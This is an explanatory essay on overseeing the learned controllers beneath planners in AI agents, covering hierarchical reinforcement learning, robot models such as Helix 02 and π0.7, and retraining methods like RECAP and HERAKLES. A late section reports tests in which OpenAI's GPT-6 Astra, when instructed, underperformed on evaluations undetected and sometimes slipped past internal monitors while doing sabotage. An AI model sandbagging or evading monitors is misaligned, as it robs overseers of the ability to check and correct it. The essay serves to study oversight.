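# Oversight of learned low-level policies inside AI agent systems

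## Planners and the learned controllers beneath them

Many AI systems that act in the world divide the work between layers. The upper layer, the planner, takes an instruction and chooses the steps. One or more controllers beneath it carry out those steps. Engineers can write a controller by hand, but they often train one instead. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the system observes to what it does next. Some of these policies keep learning after the system is in use.

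Suppose someone tells a household robot to clear the table. The planner uses camera images to produce a plan to put the plates in the dishwasher and the half-full glass in the sink, and to leave the candle where it is. To move the glass, the planner calls a learned carrying controller and gives it a subgoal, or intermediate result to achieve, which is the glass standing in the sink. The controller determines all the movements in between, including how hard the fingers squeeze, how fast the arm swings, how far the glass tilts, and how close it passes to the child still sitting at the table.

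Oversight means any arrangement by which people, or a process they trust, can detect, stop and correct what a component does. Oversight of the planner is fairly easy to picture, since someone can read its list of steps before the robot moves and strike out a bad one. It is less obvious whether that also covers the controller that does the carrying, or whether the controller needs its own monitoring and correction. The answer depends largely on how the layers split the work and what passes between them.

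### Why agents have layers

The usual engineering argument for layers is speed. The textbook section *Hierarchical Control* considers a robot with a single reasoning engine that takes in a full description of the world and outputs every movement. The section rejects this design as too slow, because a robot about to hit a chair has no time to deliberate about distant goals. In a layered design, the lower layers run faster and look less far ahead. Each layer treats everything below it as a "virtual body" that accepts commands and returns reports.

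The textbook represents a layer as three functions of the same inputs: the layer's memory (S), reports from below (Pₗ) and commands from above (Cₕ).

- remember: S × Pₗ × Cₕ → S, which updates the layer's memory
- command: S × Pₗ × Cₕ → Cₗ, which produces the orders for the layer below
- tell: S × Pₗ × Cₕ → Pₕ, which produces the report for the layer above

The *tell* function matters most for oversight, because an upper layer with no sensors of its own receives nothing that *tell* omits.

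The textbook's example is a delivery robot with one whisker as a touch sensor. The top layer holds a list of named places, converts the next name into coordinates and passes these down with a limit of 200 steps. The middle layer steers towards the coordinates and turns left whenever the whisker touches something. When the robot arrives or runs out of steps, the middle layer reports only yes or no. The top layer moves on to the next place either way, so a robot that spent 200 steps against a chair leg gets the same next command as one that arrived. The example is deliberately minimal, and any serious planner would check the answer. But the answer would still show only whether the robot arrived, not what it bumped into on the way.

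### Options

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, has a standard definition of a callable controller. In the basic theory time runs in ticks. At each tick the system is in some state, takes one action and receives a reward. "Carry the glass to the sink" does not fit into a tick. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, therefore introduced the option, a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

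- I is the set of states in which the option may start
- π is its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state
- β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there

Once the planner picks an option, π selects an action and the world moves to a new state. The option then stops with probability β; otherwise, π selects another action. In their example, opening a door, I contains the states with a door present, π is the policy for reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and β ends the option once the door is open. For the carrying controller, I would contain the states with a glass within reach, and β would be 1 once the glass is in the sink. β can also end an option when something unexpected has pushed the controller outside the states it was built for. This gives some protection, but only against surprises that the controller's designer or training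 provided for. A time limit needs a small extension of the theory, because the decision to stop then depends on how long the option has been running as well as on the current state.

A planner in this scheme is a policy over options. It picks one, waits for it to end, and picks the next. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement call-and-return in their survey of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, and point out that it can reduce hundreds of elementary steps to a handful of decisions. That saving is the reason for having options, but it also means that the planner decides nothing while an option is running.

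Sutton and colleagues showed that a planner need not wait for an option to finish. At every tick, it can compare Q(s, o), the reward it can expect from state s if it continues with option o, with V(s), the reward it can expect if it chooses afresh. They proved that switching whenever V(s) is higher never yields less expected reward than completing every option. In a navigation task with seven landmarks, the best route that went all the way to each landmark took 600 steps. With interruption, the route took 474 steps, compared with 425 for the best possible path. The comparison adds little computation, but it requires the current state at every tick and includes only what the reward measures, so a tilting glass will not trigger a switch if the reward doesn't account for spilt water.

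### Managers and workers

The options framework does not specify where the controller's behaviour comes from. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) proposed that the upper layer should train the lower one. Its system is a chain of managers and sub-managers, each a table of learned values. A manager sets its sub-manager a task and rewards it for completing that task, whether or not the task serves the larger goal.

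The layered system was tested on a maze of 32 by 32 squares. The top manager covers the whole maze, and each level below splits every area into quarters, with one manager for each quarter. A command is either a compass direction or an order to search the current area. The layered system learned more slowly than an ordinary learner at first, because many of its early moves didn't carry out any order from above, but later it learned much faster.

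One feature of this design that matters for oversight is that controllers learn what commands mean. A sub-manager does not understand its orders at first, and Dayan and Hinton say that after learning, an order's meaning to the sub-manager is how it influences the sub-manager's choices. So if the planner tells the carrying controller to go gently, "gently" means whatever the controller learned in training to do in response to that word.

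Dayan and Hinton also hide information deliberately. A manager receives the state of the world only at the level of detail of its own choices, and it is not told what choices the levels below made to carry out its command. It needs only to be told whether the task is complete and roughly what it cost. They concede that the hidden detail may determine what happens next, which can make the upper layer's problem insoluble. This can happen to a planner that receives "plate in hand" but not "wet plate, held by two fingertips".

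Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) rebuilt feudal reinforcement learning with neural networks in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the now common names Manager and Worker. The Manager sets goals for the Worker but never specifies how to reach them.

### What a command says and what it leaves out

Deciding what to do and deciding how to do it are less separate than they sound. The boundary depends on the form of the command, and at least five forms are in use.

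The simplest command is a name or number that picks one skill from a list. A skill is a reusable controller or stored procedure that a planner can call. "Run skill 3" tells the robot which behaviour to start but, unless the command takes arguments, doesn't specify details such as which glass to carry. People can usually read a list of names, but a system may also generate the names itself. Klissarov and colleagues describe methods in which a system discovers and labels its own skills. Training requires only that the labelled behaviours be distinguishable from one another, so skill 3 is defined only by how it differs from skills 1, 2 and 4.

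A target state, such as coordinates for the delivery robot or a set of joint angles for an arm, is a more exact command. Anyone can check it, because the robot has arrived once its distance from the target falls below a threshold. But a target state doesn't specify the route, so an arm could move a glass to the right coordinates and hit someone's head on the way.

Then there are vectors, lists of numbers whose meaning the networks work out during training. In the system of Vezhnevets and colleagues, the Manager's command is a direction in a space of internal states that the Manager itself learns. The Worker earns reward according to how closely the recent change in that internal state points the same way:

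rₜ = (1/c) Σᵢ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), for i from 1 to c

Here s is the internal state, g is the commanded direction, and c is the number of ticks the Manager looks ahead, which the researchers set to 10. A vector can express finer distinctions than any list of names, but a person cannot read it. To interpret the Manager's directions in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers had to search for the later frames that best matched each one. These turned out to be sensible waypoints, which is encouraging, but establishing this took an investigation after the fact.

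An instruction written as a sentence is readable by anyone but vague. *π0.7*, a paper by Ai, Amin and colleagues on a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, observes that "open the fridge door" does not tell the arm how to grasp the handle. Similarly, "carry the glass to the sink" does not specify grip, speed or tilt.

Alongside a written instruction, π0.7 can receive generated images of how the scene should look a few seconds later, from several cameras at once. The wrist camera's view shows where the gripper should be, which settles much of what the instruction leaves open. Ai and colleagues found that the network trained significantly faster with such images, because it only had to infer the movement that leads from the present frame to the future one. However, the images do not show how much force to apply, the path the robot should take, or anything outside the cameras'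 view.

Commands can also specify how a task should be done. A π0.7 prompt can state a speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the behaviour contains a mistake. When the model runs, Ai and colleagues always ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. But the meaning of those labels comes from the people who annotated the training data, who coarsely marked things such as a failed grasp or the wrong subtask. Whether narrowly missing a child's ear counts as a mistake depends on whether the annotators marked such events.

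### Figure's Helix 02

*Introducing Helix 02* describes the three-layer model that the American company Figure built for its humanoid household robot. System 2 interprets the scene and the spoken request and outputs a sequence of vectors. System 1 uses these and the sensor readings to set target positions for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 turns the targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced.

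System 0 is a small network with 10 million parameters. Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of human motion, entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments. It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure gives no parameter count for the upper two layers and describes System 2's speed only as slow.

In the main demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen with no human help. It took four minutes and 61 actions, or about one action every four seconds. If each action corresponded to one System 2 command, which Figure does not state, then for each command System 1 issued about 800 sets of joint targets and System 0 issued about 4,000 motor commands. When its hands were full, the robot shut a drawer with its hip. Figure does not say which layer chose to use the hip. This matters for oversight because a person reading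 the command "close the drawer" would have approved it without picturing that movement.

Figure has since moved on to Helix 2.5. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the company trained the new model from scratch on recordings of human behaviour, whereas Helix 02 started from an existing vision-language model. In tests across 30 homes new to the robot, pretraining on those recordings raised the rate of fully completed tasks from 9% to 56%. Figure used the same network, unchanged, in every home and counted a run as failed if a person had to step in for safety. These are the company's own numbers, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not been independently peer reviewed.

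### Physical Intelligence's π0.7

π0.7 is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. It has about 5 billion parameters. Most of them belong to a vision-language model that processes the images and the text, and 860 million belong to an "action expert", which produces the movements.

Two other networks supply the commands. A high-level policy, built on the same architecture, breaks "clean the kitchen" into subtasks such as "open the fridge door". An image generator, which Ai and colleagues adapted from a 14-billion-parameter model, generates the subgoal images. It produces a new set when the subtask changes or after four seconds, whichever comes first. The action expert outputs movements in blocks of 50 steps, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of those steps before the network computes the next block. Most of the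 robots run at 50 steps a second, so the model revises its movements two or three times a second.

A person can do the planner's job. *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's post on the model of that name, describes a robot trying to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, an appliance it had barely encountered in training. Given only the overall instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then trained a high-level policy on those spoken steps, without adding any movement data. On five such tasks, Ai and colleagues found that the robot alone roughly matched the robot with a human coach. The planner can therefore change a great deal without any change to the controller.

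That supports treating the controller as a component that follows instructions, but another of their experiments, on clearing tables, suggests that not every controller can be treated this way. In the training data, dishes always went into one bin and rubbish into another. Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse. They explain that a model which has always seen one behaviour in a given scene will often repeat it even when instructed otherwise. The company's earlier models struggled with this task, and π0.7 did significantly better. A planner directing one of the earlier models could have given the correct command and the dishes could still have gone into the wrong bin.

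The controller also makes choices that its instructions leave open. When π0.7 folded shirts on a pair of heavy industrial arms, without any laundry data from those arms, it gripped the cloth from straight above, though the instruction did not specify a grip. It had learned from demonstrations on a smaller robot, whose human operators often tilted the gripper. The new grip suited the bigger arms better, and the robot succeeded in 80% of trials, about the same rate as expert operators who were new to the task on that machine.

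The planner and controller can also come from different companies. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026), who upload their own data, adapt a model and run it through the firm's servers. The firm says it can update the underlying models rapidly. A company that runs a table-clearing robot on this service might understand its own planner thoroughly but know the controller only as something it calls over a network.

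Both of these robots have a visible boundary between the layers, where an engineer could record the commands. Klissarov and colleagues warn against assuming that every system has one. They argue that hierarchy comes from how a system learns and defines its behaviour, and that a single undivided network may hold subgoals implicitly in its parameters. An engineer would have no commands to record in such a network.

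### Language models that call stored skills

Software agents have the same structure, with a large language model as the planner and skills that are often pieces of code. Klissarov and colleagues define options broadly enough to include these skills. Each part of an option can be a neural network or a program, and the planner can identify an option by a phrase in ordinary language. In their example, a robot's language model plans over meaningful skills instead of searching through sequences of motor commands.

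The table-clearing robot could work this way. Suppose that after clearing several tables, its planner saves a routine called "clear one place setting", which calls the carrying controller once for each plate, glass and fork. The next evening, the planner calls the routine by name. The language model now handles place settings, the routine handles individual objects, and the controller handles grip and motion. For a table of four, a log of the planner's decisions would show four calls to the routine but not the individual objects it cleared.

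Klissarov and colleagues compare skills to a software library, which lets its user focus on the whole program without understanding how each function works. As with a library, hiding the details also creates risks. In their example, a ready-made door-opening skill fails on a stuck door because it doesn't include the push and jiggle the door needs. A planner that no longer deals with the details of opening doors is badly placed to notice why the skill failed.

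Stored code differs from a trained network in that a person can read it line by line, and it stays the same until a person or the agent rewrites it. Nobody can read the carrying controller's parameters that way to learn how it grips a wet glass. But many agents will contain both kinds of skill, and the planner uses both in the same way, by sending a skill's name and receiving a result.

### Three answers

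One view is that overseeing the planner is enough, because controllers only fill in the details of commands that people can read, veto and correct.

Learned controllers need oversight of their own because a controller can go wrong even when the planner's command is good. This oversight includes monitoring controllers while they run and checking every update to their parameters or stored skills.

The remaining option is to rely on output limits, which are checks outside the controller that block or replace its unsafe outputs. They are meant to ensure that the glass moves slowly near the child, whatever the controller has learned.

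## How a controller improves with use

A controller's learned behavior can change after the robot arrives in someone's kitchen. A controller that spills water while carrying a glass in its first week may carry the same glass steadily a few months later. People call this improving with use, but the phrase covers several processes, and an overseer needs to check different things for each.

A controller can learn during a task. For example, if a glass slips in a robot's hand, the software can adjust the controller's parameters so that the fingers grip the next glass harder. Nobody can test beforehand the exact version of the controller that will carry that next glass. A language-model planner can also adapt while its parameters stay the same. Klissarov and colleagues describe systems that put a record of earlier attempts into the model's prompt and ask it to revise the code that selects skills.

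In periodic retraining, the controller stays fixed while the robot works. Recordings of the robot's attempts go back to the developer, who trains a new version and installs it. Each version stays the same long enough for someone to test it.

An agent can also add to a library of skills. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, does this while its language model stays frozen, as Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025) note in *HERAKLES*. A new skill doesn't change the old ones, but it gives the planner more plans to choose from.

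### Retraining on deployment data: RECAP

Physical Intelligence used periodic retraining to produce π*0.6, an older model than π0.7. It calls this reinforcement learning (RL) method RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies".

In its post on the model, *π*0.6* (2025), the company explains why imitating people is not enough. A model that has only seen human demonstrations makes small mistakes, such as gripping a cup slightly off centre. Each mistake puts the robot in a situation a little unlike the demonstrations, where a bigger mistake is more likely. Recordings of the robot's own attempts would cover these situations, but a model that copied them would learn to repeat its mistakes. RECAP therefore scores the actions in the recordings and trains the model on both good and bad actions, together with their scores.

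In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) start with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. They fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task, then have it attempt that task. Some attempts run without human help. In others, an expert watches and takes over when the robot goes wrong, which produces a recording of how to recover from a mistake the robot actually makes. People then label each attempt a success or a failure.

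These labels determine the reward at each step t:

- 0 if the attempt ends in success at t
- −C if it ends in failure at t, where C is a large constant
- −1 at every other step

A separate network, the value function V, learns from the recordings to predict the total reward still to come, given the camera images and the instruction. For an attempt that is going well, the prediction is roughly minus the number of steps left.

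The researchers then compute the advantage of each action, which measures whether things went better or worse than the value function had predicted:

A(oₜ, aₜ) = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

Here o is what the robot observes, a is its action, r is the reward, and n is 50 steps, or one second on this robot. Suppose that the value function predicts 400 more steps when the carrying controller reaches for the glass, and 330 a second later. The robot has spent 50 steps and come 70 steps closer to finishing, so the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20. If a poor grip leaves it with 380 steps to go, the advantage is −30. (In practice the researchers rescale the values to lie between −1 and 0.)

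The calculation lets RECAP trace a late failure to an early error. In Physical Intelligence's example, a robot picks up an espresso machine's portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) at the wrong angle. The robot struggles only later, when it tries to insert the portafilter, but the output of a good value function drops at the grasp.

Next, a threshold turns every advantage into a positive or negative label. In the usual setting, about 40% of the robot's own data counts as positive (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, π*0.6 preprint, 2025). Human corrections always count as positive. The label enters the model's input as text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and the model learns which movements go with which label. When the robot is working, the input always contains the positive label.

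The mathematics behind this step starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which stands for the mixture of people and earlier controllers that produced the data. The improved policy is:

π̂(a | o, ℓ) ∝ π_ref(a | o, ℓ) × [π_ref(a | I, o, ℓ) / π_ref(a | o, ℓ)]^β

Here ℓ is the instruction and I means that the action's advantage exceeds the threshold. When β is 1, the formula reduces to π_ref(a | I, o, ℓ), which describes how the old mixture behaved when it did well. Amin and colleagues draw on a proof that a policy of this form gets at least as much expected reward as the old one. The proof assumes correct advantages, but RECAP has to estimate them. Setting β above 1 favours high-advantage actions more strongly, but the researchers found that high settings could make the robot's motions too aggressive.

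The cycle can then repeat with recordings from the new version. Each round takes, on average, about 200 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. The researchers restart each round from the original pre-trained model because they found this helped avoid drift. The new controller therefore comes from a fresh training run on a larger set of recordings, so an overseer can't treat it as a small edit of the one people have been watching.

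The same network does some of the planning in this system. It first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and then produces movements to match. The advantage label comes after the subtask text, so it affects only the movements. After an update, the logged subtask could be the same as before while the arm carries it out differently.

### What RECAP achieved, and how much help it needed

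Amin and colleagues tested the method on a stationary two-armed robot. They measured the success rate and the throughput (successful completions per hour). The table combines their results with the data counts in the preprint.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up 50%; success above 90% |
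| Fold varied laundry, scored on a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Assemble boxes in a factory | 600 seconds | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput fell, then showed a twofold gain in the second round |

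The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry, and it once made espresso for 13 hours straight. These are the developer's own measurements, and the researchers tested each controller in the setting where they had collected its data. The results are good evidence that retraining adapts a controller to its workplace, but they don't show how the retrained controller behaves elsewhere.

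People still did much of the work. They intervened in about half of the espresso attempts and more than a third of the box attempts, judged the outcomes, and reset the scene between attempts. The T-shirt task used no corrections because, according to Amin and colleagues, the controller became hard for human experts to correct as it approached their speed. This matters to anyone relying on a person to step in.

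In another experiment, the researchers tried to fix a single fault, which was that the robot often folded an orange T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of RECAP, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. According to the main text, the robot learned this entirely from its own attempts, but the preprint's appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the experiment alongside about 1,000 autonomous ones. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from human corrections.

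### Moving work from the planner to the controller: HERAKLES

RECAP makes a controller better at the tasks it already performs. In HERAKLES, the controller takes on more over time, gradually handling sequences that the planner used to break into subgoals.

Carta and colleagues tested HERAKLES in Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft in which many goals depend on earlier ones. For instance, a player needs a crafting table before making a wooden pickaxe. The planner is a 7-billion-parameter language model that reads a description of the scene. The controller is a 2-million-parameter network that receives the image and chooses elementary actions.

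At first, the planner can call little more than those elementary actions. It strings them together until it reaches a goal. The controller then trains on the recording, using each segment as an example of how to achieve its own subgoal and the entire sequence as an example of how to achieve the overall goal. After enough successes, the controller can reach the overall goal in one call, and the planner can use that call as a step towards a harder goal.

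In the dining table example, "clear one place setting" could become a single call in this way. The sequence would exist only in the controller's parameters, so a person couldn't read it as they can the stored routine of that name. This resembles training a fast policy on a planner's outputs, except that the controller also keeps learning from its own attempts.

A competence estimator decides which subgoals the planner may call. It is another learned model, trained on recent attempts, and it predicts the probability C(o, g) that the controller will achieve goal g given the current observation o. Before each decision, the system includes each goal in the planner's menu with probability:

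p = max(C(o, g), ε)

Most of the goals that appear are therefore ones the controller can probably reach. The small constant ε lets other goals appear occasionally. Without it, a goal with a low score would never appear, so the controller would never practise it and the score would stay low.

HERAKLES also discounts rewards according to how many decisions the planner makes, which encourages the planner to hand longer stretches of behaviour to the controller. This is efficient, but it makes the agent harder to oversee by reading its plan, because the plan gets shorter and describes less of what will happen as the agent improves.

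Carta and colleagues ran each system for 250,000 steps. The other methods improved faster at first but levelled off after the easy goals, while HERAKLES kept improving. BOSS, which uses a frozen language-model planner, learned no skill harder than placing a table, whereas HERAKLES learned to make a stone pickaxe. On "collect 4 woods", a goal absent from training, HERAKLES succeeded 91% of the time and the best other method 55%.

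HERAKLES made a wooden pickaxe in 47% of attempts, with results that varied widely across five runs, while a language model that chose only elementary actions succeeded in 75%. The same language model almost never made the closely related wooden sword, which HERAKLES made 40% of the time without training on it. These tests took place in a game with a list of goals fixed in advance, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show that a household robot could use it safely.

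### Why learning below disturbs the layer above

A planner needs some description of what its skills do, such as a set of learned values, a model that predicts where each skill will end, or a few sentences in a prompt. An update to the controller can make any of these outdated, because the same command now has a different effect. Klissarov and colleagues treat this as a basic difficulty of layered learning. The components depend on one another, so learning in one changes the learning problem for the others.

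Small changes in a controller can matter a lot to a plan. Suppose clearing the table takes five calls to the carrying controller, and each call independently succeeds 90% of the time. The whole plan succeeds with probability 0.90⁵, or 59%. Loading everything onto a tray and making a single trip works 75% of the time, so the planner chooses the tray.

An update then raises the controller's success rate to 98% per call without changing any command names. The five-call plan now succeeds with probability 0.98⁵, or 90%, but a planner using the old estimate still chooses the tray, which is now the worse option. Even an update that halved the failures, from 10% to 5% per call, would raise the five-call plan's success rate to 77% and make it the better choice.

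The error is worse in the other direction. If an update lowers the success rate from 98% to 90%, perhaps because the new training data contained few wet glasses, the planner will choose the five-call plan because it estimates a 90% chance of success, but the plan will fail about two times in five.

Outdated estimates can also be hard to correct. When a skill fails from some starting position, an agent that learns where its skills work will call the skill there less often. The controller then gets less of the practice it needs, and Klissarov and colleagues warn that the set of permitted starting positions can shrink over the agent's lifetime. One remedy is to add a bonus for trying a skill where practice is most likely to improve it, and the constant ε in HERAKLES serves a similar purpose. Both methods require the agent to sometimes call a skill that will probably fail, which does little harm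 in a game but can break objects in a real kitchen.

### Keeping the planner's picture up to date

The simplest remedy is to train the controller first and then freeze it, so that it no longer changes while the planner learns. Nachum and colleagues tried this in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the HIRO method. They found that a controller became better at meeting the planner's subgoals when it kept learning as the agent reached new parts of its environment. Freezing gives up that benefit, and in a deployed robot it prevents the controller from improving with use.

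HIRO lets both the planner and the controller learn, and corrects the planner's old experience to account for changes in the controller. *SHIRO* (2022), which builds on HIRO, describes the method as follows. Every few steps, the planner issues a subgoal g, which is a desired change in the state s. The controller's reward is −‖s + g − s′‖, so it falls as the new state s′ gets further from the requested one. When the planner later trains on an old record, HIRO replaces the recorded subgoal with one that would make the current controller act as the old one did.

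For example, an old record might show that the planner ordered the hand to move 30 centimetres to the left and a poorly trained controller moved it only 20. The current controller moves the hand exactly as far as the planner orders, so a planner trained on the unchanged record would wrongly learn that an order for 30 centimetres produces 20. HIRO changes the order in the record to 20 so that the record matches how the current controller behaves.

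In tests by Nachum and colleagues, an agent could do quite well without this correction but did significantly better with it. They concluded that the correction was still imperfect.

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy and colleagues, 2017) instead replaces the planner's order with the state the controller actually reached, as if the controller had carried out its order perfectly. In the example above, this gives the same answer as HIRO. But if today's controller overshot every order by a quarter, HIRO would record an order for 16 centimetres, because that order now produces a movement of 20, while Levy and colleagues' method would still record 20.

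Levy and colleagues also relabel the goal itself, so that a failed attempt to reach one position becomes a successful example of reaching another. These two changes let the layers learn at the same time, but they can lead the planner to propose the shortest route it has found even when the controller cannot yet follow it. The researchers therefore add subgoal testing, in which the planner sometimes issues a subgoal as a test and receives a penalty if the current controller fails to reach it within a fixed number of actions.

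Later researchers have found both approaches useful. *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) uses all three of Levy and colleagues' techniques and reports that each was effective. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) reports that HIRO's relabelling and hindsight relabelling both sped up learning in a simulated maze, and that HIRO's did so more.

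Relabelling helps only a planner that is still training on such records. The planner in many robots will instead be a general-purpose language model that never trains on these records, perhaps from a different company than the controller. Someone then has to measure each new controller and pass the results to the planner, or build in something like HERAKLES's competence estimator. Even that estimator lags behind the controller, since it learns from the controller's past attempts.

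### What a success rate leaves out

Even if the planner has a current success rate for every skill, that rate covers only what someone chose to count as success. In RECAP, the human judges checked the quality of the folds and damage to the boxes as well as whether the robot finished, and spilling the coffee counted as a failure. Once an attempt has passed those checks, however, the reward depends only on how long it took.

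The carrying controller can take a glass to the sink by going around the child, which takes 300 steps, or by passing close to the child's head, which takes 250. Both attempts count as successes, but the shorter one earns 50 more points. RECAP will tend to give a positive label to the movements that lead to the shorter route, and retraining will make them more common. As with π0.7's mistake labels, a near miss counts against the controller only if a person marks it. HERAKLES's estimator also leaves out near misses, because it predicts only whether the controller will achieve the goal. Success rates for language-model agents likewise don't measure safety, which can decline as the agents improve themselves.

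In RECAP's T-shirt experiment, the first round of retraining brought success above 90%. Amin and colleagues report that the second round mainly increased throughput, meaning the arms finished the same job faster. A planner that tracked only successes would have had little reason to treat the second update as a change.

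## The case for overseeing only the planner

The planner, not the controller, chooses the robot's task, however much the controller changes. People who would oversee only the planner base their case on this division of labour. The planner needs goals because it sets the strategy, such as whether to clear the table now or wait until the child has finished her drink. The carrying controller needs no goals because it follows commands, much as a servomotor turns a joint to whatever angle it receives. On this view, there is no more need to check the controller's values than a servomotor's, and the safety of the whole agent depends only on whether the planner is aligned, meaning that its goals match what people want from it.

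Separating the planner from the controller also makes the problem smaller, because engineers don't have to get one powerful system right all at once. They can work on the planner's goals separately, and once tests have established that a controller follows its commands, nobody has to check each movement. People already run fast automated systems that have no values. Trading programs, for example, place orders too quickly for anyone to approve, so their operators rely on automatic shutdowns when the market moves too much.

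But a component can follow its commands perfectly and still surprise people. A Python interpreter never departs from the rules of the language, yet programs regularly do things their programmers didn't expect. Automatic shutdowns work in trading because someone knew what to look for, sometimes after an earlier failure that did limited damage. A defender can reply that a narrow job limits how bad surprises can be. The carrying controller may drop a glass, but it won't scheme to stop people from switching it off, at least if it has no goals of its own, which is disputed. This reply is fairly persuasive about deliberate harm but less so about accidents, because a fast arm needs very little intelligence to injure a child.

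### Reading the planner's reasoning

A practical argument is that the planner is also easier to monitor. A language-model planner usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it acts. A person or an automated monitor can read "the child is reaching for the glass, but I can get there first" and stop the robot. The carrying controller produces only streams of joint positions, which are much harder to interpret, so people with limited time for oversight should use it to oversee the planner.

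According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says that monitoring chains of thought helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. Gizmodo also mentions a 2025 paper, whose co-authors include several OpenAI researchers, that called the method valuable but "fragile".

The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, support the second adjective. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. Forkast reports that control over the chain of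 thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

These findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, so they are evidence of what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but fewer flags are weaker evidence when the model has also become harder to monitor.

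OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is only partly reassuring for a household robot, because choosing which plate to lift next needs very little. It is uncertain how far results from a general-purpose model apply to a robot's planner, but the written record is likely to be least detailed for short, easy decisions.

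Future planners may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra uses a looped Transformer, a network that passes its internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can compute more without writing any of it out. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies following its example and extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

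As of 2026, reading a planner's chain of thought can reveal a bad plan if the planner writes it down, but finding no bad plan there doesn't show that the planner is safe. OpenAI treats alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer, and says that auditors need methods beyond reading chains of thought.

### Putting safety in the planner's objective

Another way to secure the top layer is to build safety into what the planner optimises, so that it doesn't depend on anyone reading text. The fullest design of this kind comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then at Meta. He sets it out in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), and expects that making it work will probably take many years. In a later conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues that a machine should search for solutions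 in an abstract numerical space and not in language. His planner would therefore give up most of the readability that the previous argument relies on, but it would have an explicit cost function that engineers can inspect.

The agent has six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world. A world model predicts how an action would change that state. The cost module gives each state a number, with higher numbers for worse states, and the actor looks for actions that keep the number low. The other two modules are a short-term memory and a configurator, which sets up the other modules for the current task.

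The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s)

TC(s) = Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The intrinsic cost (IC) contains the agent's basic drives, such as avoiding excessive force or a flat battery. Engineers write its terms, and training cannot alter them. The critic (TC) learns to predict future intrinsic costs and can also represent subgoals. The configurator chooses the weights u and v.

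To plan, which LeCun calls Mode-2, the agent goes through these steps:

1. Perception estimates the current state, s[0].
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T].
3. The world model predicts the result of each one: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states: F = Σₜ C(s[t]).
5. The actor changes the sequence to reduce F, repeating steps 2 to 4 until it has a low-cost sequence, ǎ[0] to ǎ[T].
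6. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, and starts again.

Suppose the robot's objective adds a penalty of 1 for each second spent carrying the glass and 10 for passing within 20 centimetres of a person. The direct route takes five seconds and passes close to the child, so its total penalty is 15. The route around her takes six seconds and has a penalty of 6, so the robot goes around, without anyone having written a rule for this child or this table. LeCun's main reason for specifying behaviour through objectives is that an agent with an objective can adapt when conditions change, whereas a fixed behaviour may stop working. The planner can also allow for uncertainty by predicting several possible outcomes and adding a further penalty to plans whose totals vary a lot, such as a route that is usually safe but occasionally ends in a collision.

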